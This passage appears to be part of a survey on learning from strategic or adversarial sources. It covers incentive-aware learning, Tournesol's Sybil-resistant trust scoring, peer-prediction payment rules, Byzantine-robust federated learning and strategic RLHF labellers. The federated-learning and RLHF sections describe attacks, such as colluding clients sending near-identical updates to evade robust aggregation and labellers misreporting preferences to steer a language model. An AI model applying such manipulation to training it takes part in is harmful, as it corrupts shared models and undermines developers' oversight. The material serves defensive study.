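These algorithms assume that the designer knows how common each type is and what each mistake costs. Zhang and Conitzer (2021), in *Incentive-Aware PAC Learning*, study a learner that has only past records. Suppose half of the records are small stores that should be rejected, and half are medium stores that should be accepted. There are no large stores in the data, but medium stores can pass as large and small ones as medium. An ordinary learner would accept medium stores and reject small ones, which fits the records perfectly. Once the rule is in use, every small store claims to be medium, and half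 of all decisions are wrong. Accepting only stores that claim to be large would produce no errors, because medium stores can make that claim and small ones can't.

Their remedy is to score each candidate rule by the decisions it would produce after every source in the data had chosen its best disguise. The amount of data needed depends on the *VC dimension* of these decisions, the largest number of cases that the available rules can label in every possible way. Disguises can raise or lower this number. In one of their examples, a bank selects customers by their savings, which customers can understate but not overstate. Whichever balances the bank accepts, everyone with at least the lowest accepted balance can qualify. Every rule therefore acts as a threshold, so the VC dimension is 1 even if the bank considers every conceivable rule.

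If the learner considers only rules that give nobody a reason to lie, the amount of data it needs has a bound that holds for any class of rules. The bound depends on the size of the largest set of types in which none can pass as another, even through a chain of imitations. For example, if head office can verify which of ten groups a store belongs to but cannot tell the members of a group apart, this size is 10. To come within 5 percentage points of the best such rule, head office would need about 10/0.05², or 4,000, records, ignoring constants and the allowance for an unlucky sample. When imitation is transitive, the same bound applies even if the learner also considers rules that give someone a reason to lie.

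Zhang and Conitzer assume that the past records are genuine and that people disguise themselves only when the finished rule is applied to them. Their method therefore offers no protection against false training data.

### Trust and voting rights on Tournesol

Tournesol is a website where volunteers compare YouTube videos and say which they would recommend more widely. Anyone can join, so it cannot rely on a fixed list of members. *Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2024) describes its scoring system, which first assigns trust based on email addresses. Users get a trust score of 1 if they confirm an address from a domain where one person cannot easily create many accounts, such as the World Health Organization's who.int. An address from a free email provider earns no trust.

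Trusted users can vouch for others. The system treats everyone as also vouching for five imaginary people, so vouching for one more friend hardly reduces the trust that earlier friends receive. Trust also falls by a fifth each time it is passed on. If a fully trusted user vouches for one person, that person receives 0.8/6, or about 0.13. If the user vouches for ten people, each receives about 0.05. No one's trust can exceed 1.

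Vouching could let an attacker pass trust to false accounts, which could then vouch for others. *Analysis of the Sybil defense of Duniter-based cryptocurrencies* (2025) examines this risk in currencies whose members certify one another. If each member can issue only a limited number of certifications, the number of false members is also limited, but that limit rises with the length of the certification chains that the system allows. Solidago instead limits the total trust that any one user can pass on. Hoang and colleagues prove that a user's vouches, including their indirect effects, can add at most four times that user's own trust to the system in total. A corrupt user with a trust score of 1 can therefore give false accounts a total trust of at most 4, however many accounts there are.

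Tournesol separates voting rights from trust because its users wanted people without trusted addresses to have some say. For each video, the system adds up the trust of everyone who rated it and allows extra voting rights of 2 plus 10 percent of that total. It then raises the least trusted raters to a common minimum that uses up the allowance, or to 1 if the allowance is large enough. Suppose 20 fully trusted users and 100 users with no trust rate a video publicly. The allowance is 4, so each untrusted user has 0.04 votes. With 1,000 untrusted accounts, each would have 0.004. This caps the weight of untrusted users as a group, so honest newcomers lose influence when many false accounts rate the same video.

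The system applies a final limit when it combines ratings, using a modified quantile that starts at zero and needs votes to move it. A user with one full vote can change a video's score by at most 0.1 at this step, or about 10 points on the displayed scale from −100 to 100. If nobody with any trust has rated a video, false accounts have at most two votes between them, which can move its score by about 20 points.

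Hoang and colleagues tested the system on simulated users, some of whom gave the opposite of honest ratings. The final scores matched the true ones more closely when more users were trustworthy. With a strict limit on each user's influence, the final scores correlated positively with the true ones even when most users were untrustworthy (the paper has "trustworthy" here, apparently by mistake). When most users were trustworthy, a looser limit gave more accurate scores. The simulation assumed that every user with a trusted email address was honest, and the attackers did not adapt to the system, so it is weak evidence of how the system would handle an attacker who steals or buys trusted accounts.

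Tournesol has used Solidago since September 2023. By the time of the paper, over 10,000 active users had made over 190,000 comparisons of more than 35,000 videos. Several active users welcomed the change, but Hoang and colleagues did not collect feedback systematically. They also did not report how the system performed against real attacks.

Platforms can also try to detect false accounts directly. *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services* (2015) tested a method that uses the links between devices to detect simulated devices that feed false data to a map. Large groups of false devices were easier to detect than small ones. The method ranked a random real device above a random false one 90 percent of the time when there were 20 false devices and 99 percent of the time when there were 100.

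### Limiting the damage without verified groups

Solidago uses trusted email domains to decide which accounts to trust initially. Christiano (2014), in *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems*, shows how honest users can protect one another without any initially trusted accounts. In each round, two users can interact, for example by trading, and either can refuse. Honest users follow the protocol and report how the interaction went. Dishonest users can do anything, and the results are noisy enough that one bad experience is little evidence that the other user is dishonest.

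The protocol stores a probability of interacting for every pair of users, all starting at 1. After each round, a learning algorithm lowers this probability for some pairs and raises it for others. If a set of honest users were earning much less than they would by dealing only with one another, cutting them off from everyone else and joining them together would be a clear improvement. The learning algorithm would already have captured most of the gain from any such change, so their losses cannot be large. This argument applies to every set of honest users at once, including groups with incompatible tastes, and the protocol does not need to identify who is honest.

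If there are k rounds per user and payoffs range from −ρ to ρ, each dishonest user causes the honest users a total loss of order ρk^(2/3). Christiano also proves that no protocol can reduce this loss below order ρ√k. For k = 1,000, these losses are about 100ρ and 32ρ, ignoring constants. The guarantee holds when payoffs are equal on average within each honest pair, when users can pay each other to even out their payoffs, or when users choose among things, such as films, that gain nothing from being chosen.

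Christiano estimates that, under the proved bound, each user might need tens of thousands of interactions to benefit in plausible cases, and that better bounds could reduce this to hundreds.

The protocol also assumes verifiable identities. It limits the damage from each account, but not from one actor with many accounts. Christiano's later method for collaborative prediction has the same limitation. If 90% of accounts are false and k = 1,000, the bound on losses is about 1,000ρ per honest user. With random pairings, honest users could earn at most about 200ρ each from one another, so the guarantee is worse than what they would get by refusing every interaction. Solidago's cap on untrusted votes does not weaken this way as the number of accounts grows, but it needs trusted users to outvote the false accounts.

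Christiano acknowledges that his bounds are not tight enough to discourage Sybil attacks and suggests charging a deposit. A new user would pay at least ρ before each interaction with an established user and might get it back if the interaction went well. Honest users could recover their deposits over time, while an attacker would have to pay for the damage each false account did.

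## Paying and scoring contributors when the truth cannot be checked

A deposit works only if someone can later tell whether an interaction went well. When people label photographs or grade essays, nobody may ever check the answers, and the raters may not care what model the learner fits. Truthful rules without payment, such as taking the median, then give them no reason to make an effort.

*Peer prediction* instead pays a source according to how its report compares with another source's report. It assumes that sources care only about their pay and effort, so it does not cover a restaurant owner who writes bad reviews of a rival to win over the rival's customers.

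### Paying for more agreement than chance would produce

The simplest scheme, *output agreement*, pays two raters whenever their answers match. Both raters can earn the maximum without looking at the items if they give the same answer every time. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) prevents this with the *correlated agreement* rule, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance.

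Suppose two raters judge whether coat designs are good or bad, and each finds 55 percent of them good. The frequencies below come from an example by Shnayder and colleagues.

| Opinions of the two raters | Frequency for the same design | Frequency for two unrelated designs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| good, good | 0.40 | 0.3025 | +0.0975 |
| good, bad | 0.15 | 0.2475 | −0.0975 |
| bad, good | 0.15 | 0.2475 | −0.0975 |
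| bad, bad | 0.30 | 0.2025 | +0.0975 |

With two labels, the rule works as follows:

1. Give each rater at least two designs, with at least one in common and at least three in total.
2. Once both have answered, pick a design that both judged, and a different extra design for each rater. The raters must not know in advance which designs will play which role.
3. Pay each rater one unit if their answers on the shared design match, and deduct one unit if their answers on the two extra designs match.

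| Behaviour | Chance of a match on the shared design | Chance of a match on the extra designs | Expected pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 0.70 | 0.505 | 0.195 |
| Both always answer "good" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| One honest, one always answers "good" | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0 |
| One honest, one reverses every answer | 0.30 | 0.495 | −0.195 |
| Both reverse every answer | 0.70 | 0.505 | 0.195 |

A rater who always gives the same answer matches the other rater just as often on unrelated designs as on the shared one, so the deduction cancels the reward. Random guessing also earns nothing. The learner can set the unit high enough to compensate raters for their effort. If a rater judges two designs per payment and each takes 10 cents' worth of effort, the unit must be worth more than about $1.03.

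With more than two labels, rewarding only identical answers can encourage graders to misreport. For example, when one grader gives an essay 1 out of 5, the other becomes more likely to give it a 1 or a 2. Both can then earn more by reporting 1 whenever they think the grade should be 1 or 2. The correlated agreement rule removes this incentive by counting any pair of answers as a match if it occurs more often than chance predicts. Shnayder and colleagues examined 325,523 grades that students on online courses gave one another. The condition that makes it safe to reward only identical answers held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none of the questions with more than three.

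The proof that honesty pays best uses the differences in the last column of the first table. A rater's expected pay is the sum of the differences for the pairs of opinions that lead to a match. Honest raters match on exactly the pairs with positive differences, and no other selection has a larger sum. If one rater ignores the designs, whether the two match depends only on the other rater's opinion. The differences for each opinion add up to zero, so the expected pay is zero.

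The rule also assumes that the items are alike before anyone looks at them, but a map service may ask both whether a restaurant is noisy and whether it serves wine. In *Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Tasks*, Mandal, Leifer and colleagues (2016) give an example with three different questions in which honest raters lose 0.08 units on average, while a rater who always answers "no" gains about 0.15 when paired with an honest partner. To fix this, they calculate the chance agreement for each question from the other questions that the learner might use for the deduction. The useful public information here is the type of question, not anything about the source.

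Another problem is that raters usually know more than they can report. In *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports*, Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025) suppose that each rater forms a precise impression of quality but can report only "high" or "low". Impressions average zero, and the learner asks raters to report "high" when their impression is above 0.1. A rater with an impression of 0.11 expects another rater's impression to be closer to zero, because impressions are partly noise, and so sees only a 48 percent chance that the other will report "high". Under output agreement, which pays raters when their reports match, this rater does better to report "low". As other raters do the same, the threshold for reporting "high" rises until everyone reports "low" on everything.

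Subtracting chance agreement prevents this collapse. But in the same example, the threshold drifts back to zero, which is the average impression, so the learner cannot make "high" mean "in the top tenth". Frongillo and colleagues suggest offering more answer options, such as low, medium and high, and then merging them into two categories.

### Scoring raters by cluster

Raters can also differ from one another. *Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Users* (Agarwal, Mandal and colleagues, 2020) describes students who grade essays from A to E. Some grade accurately, some use only A and E, and contrarians give good grades to bad essays. Correlated agreement would still work if the learner knew the table of differences for every pair of raters, but 1,000 raters form 499,500 pairs, which is too many tables to estimate. Agarwal and colleagues therefore sort raters into clusters and use one average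 table for each pair of clusters, including each cluster paired with itself, so four clusters need only ten tables.

In their example with two labels, raters P and Q tend to agree, as do R and S, but the two camps tend to disagree. The difference for a pair of matching answers is 0.15 within each camp. Across the camps, it is −0.15 for P with R and for Q with S, and −0.05 for the other two pairs. The table shows the results for different numbers of clusters, assuming the learner estimates the average tables perfectly. The clustering error is the largest total gap, over all pairs of raters, between a pair's true table and the table the learner uses for that pair.

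| Clusters | Tables to estimate | Clustering error | Honest pay per rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 0.67 | 0.03 |
| Two (P and Q, R and S) | 3 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Four | 6 | 0 | 0.23 |

With one cluster, the average difference is slightly negative, so the rule pays everybody for disagreeing. If Q and S both reverse their answers, all four raters earn 0.17 instead of 0.03. With two clusters, the rule pays for agreement within each camp and disagreement between camps. Those payments are right for every pair of raters, so no lie can raise anyone's pay.

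Agarwal and colleagues prove that even a coordinated lie can raise a rater's expected pay by at most the clustering error plus the error in estimating the tables. Using more clusters reduces the clustering error, but the learner then needs more reports to estimate the additional tables. The bound can be pessimistic. With two clusters in the example, it allows a gain of 0.2, but the true gain is zero because the payments depend only on whether each difference is positive or negative. On eight datasets from crowdsourcing platforms, a fairly small number of clusters kept the clustering error low.

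The learner estimates these clusters from the reports, so they are not public groups. Agarwal and colleagues mention that a learner could instead cluster raters by observable traits, if raters with similar traits answer similarly, but they expect such traits to be unavailable in online courses. With public groups, the learner would not need data to find the clusters, and no rater could change cluster by lying. The learner would still have to estimate the tables from reports. If the groups were countries, for example, and every country had some contrarians, the incentive to lie would also remain large, however many reports the learner collected.

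### When everyone swaps the labels

Two raters who both reverse every answer earn the same 0.195 as two honest raters. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) proves that no payment rule can prevent this unless the learner knows something about how common each opinion is. This holds even if the learner also asks raters to predict one another's answers.

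The argument compares two worlds. Raters find 55 percent of designs good in world 1 and 55 percent bad in world 2, with everything else reversed to match. If all raters in world 2 swap the labels, their reports follow the same pattern as honest reports in world 1, so any payment rule pays both groups the same on average. Likewise, raters who all swap in world 1 earn the same on average as honest raters in world 2. A rule that pays more for honesty than for swapping in world 1 must therefore pay more for swapping in world 2.

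Kong and Schoenebeck consider such swaps unnatural and risky, because everyone must coordinate on a lie that may earn them no more than the truth. A hostile source might reverse its answers anyway. In *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning*, Witt, Toyoda and colleagues (2026) tested correlated agreement on participants who train a model together without sharing their raw data. One participant reversed its contributions and damaged the model but still received full pay, because a rule that learns to reward participants who regularly disagree with others also rewards those who do so to cause harm.

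Witt and colleagues instead reward only identical answers, with the usual deduction, and assume that most participants are honest. If 70 percent of the coat raters are honest and the rest reverse their answers, an honest rater earns 0.078 on average and a reverser loses the same amount. If only half are honest, both average zero. The labels must be distinct enough that two different answers never occur together more often than chance.

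### Coalitions and saboteurs

Correlated agreement needs several similar questions. With only one, the learner can use an older rule that turns each rater's answer into a forecast of the other answers and scores the forecast. *Strong Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Bounded Group Size* (Han, Tao and colleagues, 2025) calculates how large a coalition must be before it can profit from lying under this rule.

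In their example, 100 raters each see a high or a low signal, and two thirds of signals are high. A rater who sees "high" expects 80 percent of the others to have seen it too, and a rater who sees "low" expects 60 percent to have seen "low". The learner knows these figures and uses them to turn each rater's report into a forecast of another rater's report. The forecast's score is twice the probability it gave to the other rater's actual report, minus the sum of the squared probabilities. Reporting "high" scores 0.92 if the other rater also reports "high" and −0.28 if the other reports "low". When all raters report honestly, the average score is 0.627.

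Suppose k raters agree always to report "high". Each scores 0.92 against every other coalition member but averages only 0.52 against honest raters, so the coalition's average exceeds 0.627 only if k is at least 28. Members who see a low signal might refuse to join if they would lose by it, in which case the coalition needs 45 members. Han and colleagues prove that no smaller coalition can profit from any other joint lie either. The thresholds grow roughly in proportion to the crowd. Changing how the learner scores forecasts can also move them, though in this example a logarithmic score raises the lower threshold only from 28 to 29.

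Correlated agreement has no such threshold, because no two raters can earn more from each other than honest ones do, provided they have nothing else to coordinate on. But two graders could agree to call long essays good and short ones bad. If half of the essays are long, they always match on the shared essay and match half the time on the others, so each earns 0.5, compared with 0.195 for honest raters in the coat example. Random spot checks by a manager would counter this.

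Saboteurs may not care about pay. Schoenebeck, Yu and Zhang (2021), in *Information Elicitation from Rowdy Crowds*, try to keep honesty profitable for strategic raters when a share ε of the crowd is adversarial. Their simple rule matches a rater with another at random and pays half the sum of the absolute differences between how often each pair of answers occurs and how often it would occur by chance. For the coat designs, the payment for honesty is again 0.195. Even with unlimited data, the guarantee only limits the gain from lying to about 4ε. With 5 percent saboteurs, that limit is 0.2, which is more than the entire payment for honesty.

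A better rule relies on the learner knowing who gave each answer. It compares a rater with each of the other raters on a separate set of items. Each comparison produces a batch of answer pairs, and saboteurs can corrupt only their own batches. The learner then estimates the table with Qiao and Valiant's method for untrusted batches, and the possible gain from lying shrinks towards zero as the batches grow. The proof requires that fewer than one rater in 900 is a saboteur and that every pair of raters has the same table. It does not settle whether strategic raters could earn more by using different strategies from one another.

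With 1,000 raters and 100 answer pairs per batch, each rater would have to judge about 100,000 items. Schoenebeck and colleagues therefore suggest applying the rule to a small random sample of raters and paying the others nothing. A batch method that tolerates more liars could also replace Qiao and Valiant's.

### Paying with a better estimate

A learner does not need money to reward sources that want an accurate model. *Collaborative Mean Estimation Among Heterogeneous Strategic Agents* (Clinton, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies firms that can pool the data they pay to collect. Each firm wants to minimise the squared error of its estimate plus what it spends on data. Suppose four firms want to estimate the same average, and each record has a variance of 100 and costs 0.04 to collect.

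| Arrangement | Records the firm collects | Squared error | Cost of data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm works alone | 50 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| All four collect 25 and share them | 25 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| The other three share 25 each, this firm collects none | 0 | 1.33 | 0 | 1.33 |

Sharing halves each firm's total, but a firm does even better by letting the others collect the data. Requiring 25 records from each firm does not prevent this, because a firm can invent its records. It can then subtract them from the pooled average to recover the average of the 75 genuine ones. The other firms can't do the same because they don't know which records are false.

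A 2023 mechanism by Yiding Chen and others, which Clinton and colleagues build on, compares each firm's submission with those of the other firms. The more a submission differs, the more noise the mechanism adds to the data it returns to that firm. A firm that has collected nothing does not know the true average, so it cannot reliably invent records that match. Honest firms also receive some noise, because small samples differ by chance.

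The comparison is harder when firms have different costs. Suppose three firms pay 0.033, 0.066 and 0.1 per record. The combined total is lowest when the cheapest firm collects all the data, about 95 records. But that firm's own total would then be 4.2, compared with 3.6 if it worked alone, so it would refuse to take part. There would also be no other firm's data to check its records against. Clinton and colleagues therefore spread the work across more firms, so some firms with high costs may collect more than is efficient.

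Their mechanism has an equilibrium in which firms report honestly and no firm does worse than it would alone. With m firms, the combined total is at most of order √m times the best total possible under any arrangement every firm would accept. No mechanism can guarantee a factor of smaller order in the worst case, though the factor stays constant under favourable conditions. They also prove that no efficient mechanism can make honesty each firm's best choice regardless of what the others do. The method relies on public information about the sources, because the learner must know what each firm pays for each kind of data.

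Competing firms also have a reason to lie because they gain when their rivals' estimates are poor. Suppose four firms each submit an average and receive the mean of all four. If one firm adds random noise with variance v to its submission, it raises each rival's squared error by v/16, and it can subtract the noise from its own copy. If it values a rival's loss as much as an equal gain of its own, harming all three rivals is worth 3v/16 to it. Fining each firm 3/16 of the squared distance between its submission and the average of the others' would cancel this gain, and a larger fine would make adding noise a net loss. Dorner and colleagues (2024) study competitors of this kind, but firms in their model can alter their data in only two ways, each controlled by a single number.

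### Fair shares for honest data

Sources may refuse to share data if those that contribute little receive as much as those that contribute a lot. *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning* (Sim, Fan and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that rewards sources fairly and gives them a reason to be honest. The learner keeps a *validation set* of trusted records that the sources have not seen, and scores each dataset by how much it raises the log probability that a Bayesian model assigns to the validation set.

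Suppose the validation set is a single store, and the question is whether a coat sold out there. If the coat sold out in s of n stores, the model gives this a probability of (s + 1)/(n + 2), which is 1/2 with no data. A source has records from two stores, and the coat sold out in both, so the source believes the probability is 3/4. The table compares submitting each record once with submitting each twice.

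| Submission | Score if the coat sold out | Score if it did not | Score the source expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two records, both sold out | 0.41 | −0.69 | 0.131 |
| The same records twice | 0.51 | −1.10 | 0.108 |

Duplicating the records makes the model overconfident, which lowers the expected score. If the source knew the coat had sold out in the validation store, it would gain by duplicating the records, so the validation set has to stay secret.

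The learner divides the rewards by *Shapley value*, the average amount a source's data adds to the score over every order in which the sources could join. Suppose a second source also has two stores that sold out, and the validation store sold out too. Each dataset would score 0.41 alone, but together they score only 0.51, so each source gets about 0.26. A source whose data never changes the score gets nothing.

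Shapley values preserve the incentive to be honest because a source can affect only the scores of combinations that include its own data. Sim and colleagues prove that, if the other sources are honest, truthful data gives each of these combinations its highest expected score. The proof also assumes that all sources accept the same Bayesian model and that nobody can submit data under several names. Paying each source for its own data alone would make honesty the best choice whatever the others submitted, but would mean paying full price for redundant data.

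In tests on four datasets with three sources each, one source tried withholding half of its data, duplicating it, adding noise to it in two ways, and inventing records. Honest submission gave the source its highest Shapley value on every dataset. But when the researchers added a lot of noise to the validation set, withholding or corrupting data sometimes scored better than honest submission, because it made the model less confident.

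A learner without a validation set can hold back part of each source's data and use it to score the other sources. It must not score a source on that source's own held-back records, because the source could invent two sets of records that predict each other. This method is less fair than using a validation set, because two sources that contribute equally may receive different rewards. It also loses the protection that trusted records give against swapped labels. If the model treats the two labels alike, data from sources that all reverse them predict one another as well as honest data do.

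## Model updates and human feedback in AI training

A learner must see a source's data to score it, but hospitals and banks often cannot share their records. In *federated learning*, each source, called a *client*, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends a server only the changes to the model. The server cannot inspect the records behind an update, so a client can send anything. Researchers call adversarial clients *Byzantine*, after a classic puzzle about treacherous generals.

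### One round with a robust rule

Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, set out a typical training round:

1. The server sends the current model to every client.
2. Each honest client improves the model with several steps of gradient descent on its own data and sends back the result. Attackers send whatever they like.
3. The server combines the clients' changes using an aggregation rule and adds the combined change to the model.

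*Federated averaging*, the standard method, takes the mean of the clients' changes to the model, so a single attacker can move the model anywhere. Suppose the model has two coefficients and four honest clients send changes of (1, 2), (2, 1), (2, 3) and (3, 2), which average (2, 2). If an attacker sends (102, −98), the mean of all five changes is (22, −18).

| Rule | Combined change | Distance from the honest average |
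|---|---|---|
| Mean | (22, −18) | 28.3 |
| Coordinate-wise median | (2, 2) | 0 |
| Trimmed mean | (2.33, 1.67) | 0.47 |
| Geometric median | (2.31, 1.69) | 0.44 |

The trimmed mean drops the largest and smallest value of each coefficient and averages the rest. The server drops more values from each end to withstand more attackers. The median is exactly right here only because the honest values are symmetric. If the attacker sent an update ten times further away in the same direction, none of the three robust results would change.

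### Why honest differences hide attackers

Researchers rate an aggregation rule by a number κ. Whichever clients are honest, the squared distance between the rule's result and the honest average must be at most κ times the variance of the honest updates. If the honest clients all send the same update, the rule must return that update exactly. As honest updates vary more, the bound loosens and attackers can move the result further from the honest average.

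Suppose 16 clients update a single coefficient. Twelve send 0, four send 1, and the server must tolerate up to four attackers. If the four that sent 1 are the attackers, the honest clients all agree, so the rule must return 0. But those four may be honest clients with unusual customers, and the attackers may be among the twelve that sent 0. The honest updates are then eight 0s and four 1s, which average 1/3. The rule still returns 0, so its squared error is 1/9, half the honest variance of 2/9.

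In general, κ cannot be lower than

f̂ / (n − f − f̂),

where n is the number of clients, f is the true number of attackers and f̂ is the number that the server allows for. In the example, this is 4/(16 − 4 − 4), or 1/2.

The same problem recurs in every round, so it limits the final model. At the best model for the honest clients, the gradient of their average loss is zero. Chen, Zhang and Huang prove that, in the worst case, the average squared gradient during training stays at or above f̂G²/(n − f − f̂), where G² is a cap on the variance of the honest clients' gradients. More rounds of training do not lower this bound. The attackers in the proof follow the protocol, and the damage comes from the server's precautions against honest clients that look unusual. An upper bound of the same form is 7,560 times as large, so it is little help in predicting how accurate a particular model will be.

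### Guessing the number of attackers

The server rarely knows f, and the formula shows how much worse the result gets when the server allows for too many attackers. Allowing for too few is worse still, because if four clients send huge values and a trimmed mean drops only three values from each end, the remaining huge value can move the result by any amount.

Chen, Zhang and Huang tested the trimmed mean on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They divided the photographs among 16 clients, and in half of the tests, four of the clients sent random noise. The table shows the percentage of photographs that the final model classified correctly. The mix of classes differed greatly between clients in the "uneven" data and was similar in the "even" data.

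| Attackers the server allowed for | No attackers, uneven data | Four attackers, uneven data | Four attackers, even data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.6 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 51.9 | 11.5 | 25.7 |
| 4 | 48.5 | 54.6 | 75.8 |
| 7 | 43.4 | 43.7 | 74.0 |

Random guessing would score 10 percent, so missing one attacker out of four made the model useless when the data was uneven. Allowing for three attackers too many lowered accuracy by 11 percentage points with uneven data and by less than 2 points with even data. As the theory predicts, overestimating the number of attackers lowers accuracy mainly when honest clients differ.

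However, random noise is a crude attack. With uneven data and an allowance of four, the model did better with four attackers than with none, probably because the trimming then removed mostly noise instead of honest updates. A cleverer attacker would send values just inside the honest range, so these tests are better evidence that underestimating f is dangerous than that the trimmed mean is robust.

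### Learning how much each client counts

Most robust rules give equal weight to the clients that survive filtering. If filtering removes most of the clients with photographs of ships, the model will learn too little about ships. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues, 2025) instead has the server learn a weight for each client along with the model. The weights add up to 1, none may exceed a fixed cap, and only a fixed number of clients may have nonzero weight.

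In each round, the server first makes a trial update using the current weights and sends the resulting model to the clients, which report their losses on it and their new gradients. The server raises the weights of clients whose original updates point the same way as the new combined gradient, and lowers the weights of those with high losses. It then sets the lowest weights to zero and makes the real update. This takes two message exchanges per round instead of one, though the method may need fewer rounds.

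The tests used 200 clients, up to 40 percent of them attackers. With 40 percent of clients training on false labels and moderately uneven data, the method classified 70.5 percent of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, compared with 62.2 percent for the next best defence. When the data was more uneven and attackers reversed their gradients, the lead was smaller, at 59.4 percent to 56.2 percent.

The server still has to guess the number of attackers, because it must decide in advance how many clients may count. The weights also favour clients with low losses, so an honest client whose data is hard to predict could lose its influence for the same reason as an attacker.

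### Grouping similar clients

Grouping can reduce the differences among honest clients that make attackers hard to detect. In the example with 16 clients, suppose the four that sent 1 are airport stores and the rest are city stores. If the server trains a separate model for each group, honest clients within a group agree and the error floor disappears. However, smaller groups can withstand fewer attackers. The 16 clients together can withstand seven, but the four airport stores can withstand only one.

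A milder method, *nearest-neighbour mixing*, keeps one model and replaces each update with the average of the n − f̂ updates closest to it, including itself. This brings the honest updates closer together before the server applies a robust rule. One such rule, *Krum*, picks the update with the smallest total distance to its nearest neighbours. With mixing, Krum achieves the lowest possible κ up to a constant factor.

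Attackers could not choose their own public group, but they can choose their updates, which mixing and most clustering methods use to measure similarity. Ergisi, Maßny and Bitar (2025) point out in *PRODIGY* that colluders can send nearly identical updates, so that each appears to have strong support from its neighbours. When honest clients hold different data, the colluders may look like the most typical clients.

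Their remedy multiplies two scores for each client. The first is high when the client's update is fairly close to the others, leaving out its nearest and farthest neighbours. The second is high when the updates nearest to it vary. If f attackers send identical updates, their second score is zero, and the server ignores them. In tests on images, the method kept working in some settings where other robust rules failed. But f honest branches with identical data would also score zero, and colluders could avoid a zero by adding some variety to their updates.

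### Sharing only part of the model

The server can train part of a model for everyone and leave the rest to each client, rather than choosing between one model for everyone and a separate model for each group. In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning* (Toso, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), clients share the layers of a neural network that turn raw data into useful features, and each client keeps its own final layer. In every round, a client fits its final layer to its own data, then computes an update to the shared layers and sends only that update to the server. The server combines the updates with a robust rule.

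This removes the permanent error floor if a single set of shared layers suits every client. Once the shared layers are right, each honest client can fit its data by adjusting its own final layer, without changing the shared ones. The honest updates then differ only through random error, and an attacker's final layer affects no other client. Toso and colleagues prove that the remaining errors all shrink with more rounds or more data per client. The proof assumes that training starts close to the right shared layers and that the share of attackers is small enough.

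With 50 honest and five attacking clients in each round, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 38.3 to 42.1 percentage points higher than with a single shared model, rising from 46.4 to 88.5 percent in one test. On handwritten characters grouped by writer, the gain was 18.9 to 22.1 points.

The gain on CIFAR-10 probably overstates the protection against attackers. Each client held photographs from only two classes, and the researchers measured its accuracy on the same kind of data. A personal final layer only had to tell two classes apart, while the common model had to handle all ten, so much of the gain might have appeared without any attack. In a test on exam scores from 139 schools, where the task was the same for everyone, the method reduced squared error by 3.5 to 17.7 percent.

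### Paying clients not to distort their updates

Strategic clients can pull a shared model towards their own data simply by exaggerating their gradients. Suppose the five stores with estimates of 8, 9, 10, 12 and 16 train a shared forecast by gradient descent on squared error. If all are honest, the forecast settles at the mean, 11. If the fifth store multiplies all its gradients by 6, the forecast settles at 13.5. This halves the fifth store's error, from 5 to 2.5, but raises the average squared error across the five stores from 8 to 14.25.

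Chen and Wang (2026), in *Gradient Manipulation in Distributed Stochastic Gradient Descent with Strategic Agents*, discourage this with payments between clients. Their clients have no server and exchange models directly with their neighbours. After each step, every pair of neighbours calculates how sharply each one's model changed course:

‖θ(t + 1) − 2θ(t) + θ(t − 1)‖²,

where θ(t) is the list of the model's coefficients at step t. The client with the larger value pays the other an amount proportional to the difference. If the values are 0.5 and 0.2 and the payment rate is 10, the payment is 3. Both clients have all the figures, so each can check the sum, and the payments cancel out across the network.

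A client that exaggerates or adds noise to its gradients makes its model change course more sharply, so it tends to pay more. The payment rate rises during training as the steps get smaller. Chen and Wang prove that the largest distortion that profits a client shrinks to zero, that a client's total gain from lying stays bounded however long training lasts, and that the model still converges to the correct answer for convex problems. To set the rate, the designer needs an upper limit on how much clients value a better model.

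The guarantee on gains assumes that the other clients are honest and covers only two kinds of lying, exaggeration and added noise. Chen and Wang note that a malicious client could send very small gradients and might even be paid for it.

### Strategic labellers in language model training

Developers of language models often know more about their sources, because they hire the people who judge answers. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), labellers see two answers and say which is better. The developer fits a *reward model* that predicts these choices, then trains the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. A labeller with strong views may misreport which answer they think is better to shift the finished model.

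*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) assumes that each answer has d known features, such as its length or politeness. Each labeller's reward for an answer is a weighted sum of these features, with private weights. If answer A's reward is higher than answer B's by r, the labeller chooses A with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ʳ), which is 73 percent for r = 1. A strategic labeller chooses as if they had different weights. The developer wants the model with the highest average reward across all k labellers.

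Suppose there are two labellers and two features. Answer A has feature values (½, ½) and answer B has (¾, 0). Labeller 1 cares only about the first feature and labeller 2 only about the second. The developer has enough data to learn the weights that each labeller acts on.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Reward to labeller 1, true weights (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Reward to labeller 2, true weights (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0 |
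| Total if both are honest | **1** | 0.75 |
| Reward to labeller 1 under false weights (1, −1) | 0 | 0.75 |
| Total after the lie | 0.5 | **0.75** |

Labeller 1 gets answer B by pretending to dislike the second feature, which raises its reward from 0.5 to 0.75 and leaves labeller 2 with nothing. Some methods instead pick the answer that is best for the least satisfied labeller, but the same lie works against them if labeller 2 has weights of (½, ½).

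A single labeller who lies about their preferences can do almost unlimited harm. Suppose one answer suits nearly everybody, and another benefits only one labeller, and only slightly. If the second answer also has a lot of some feature that nobody cares about, that labeller can pretend to care about the feature intensely and make the second answer win.

### What strict honesty costs

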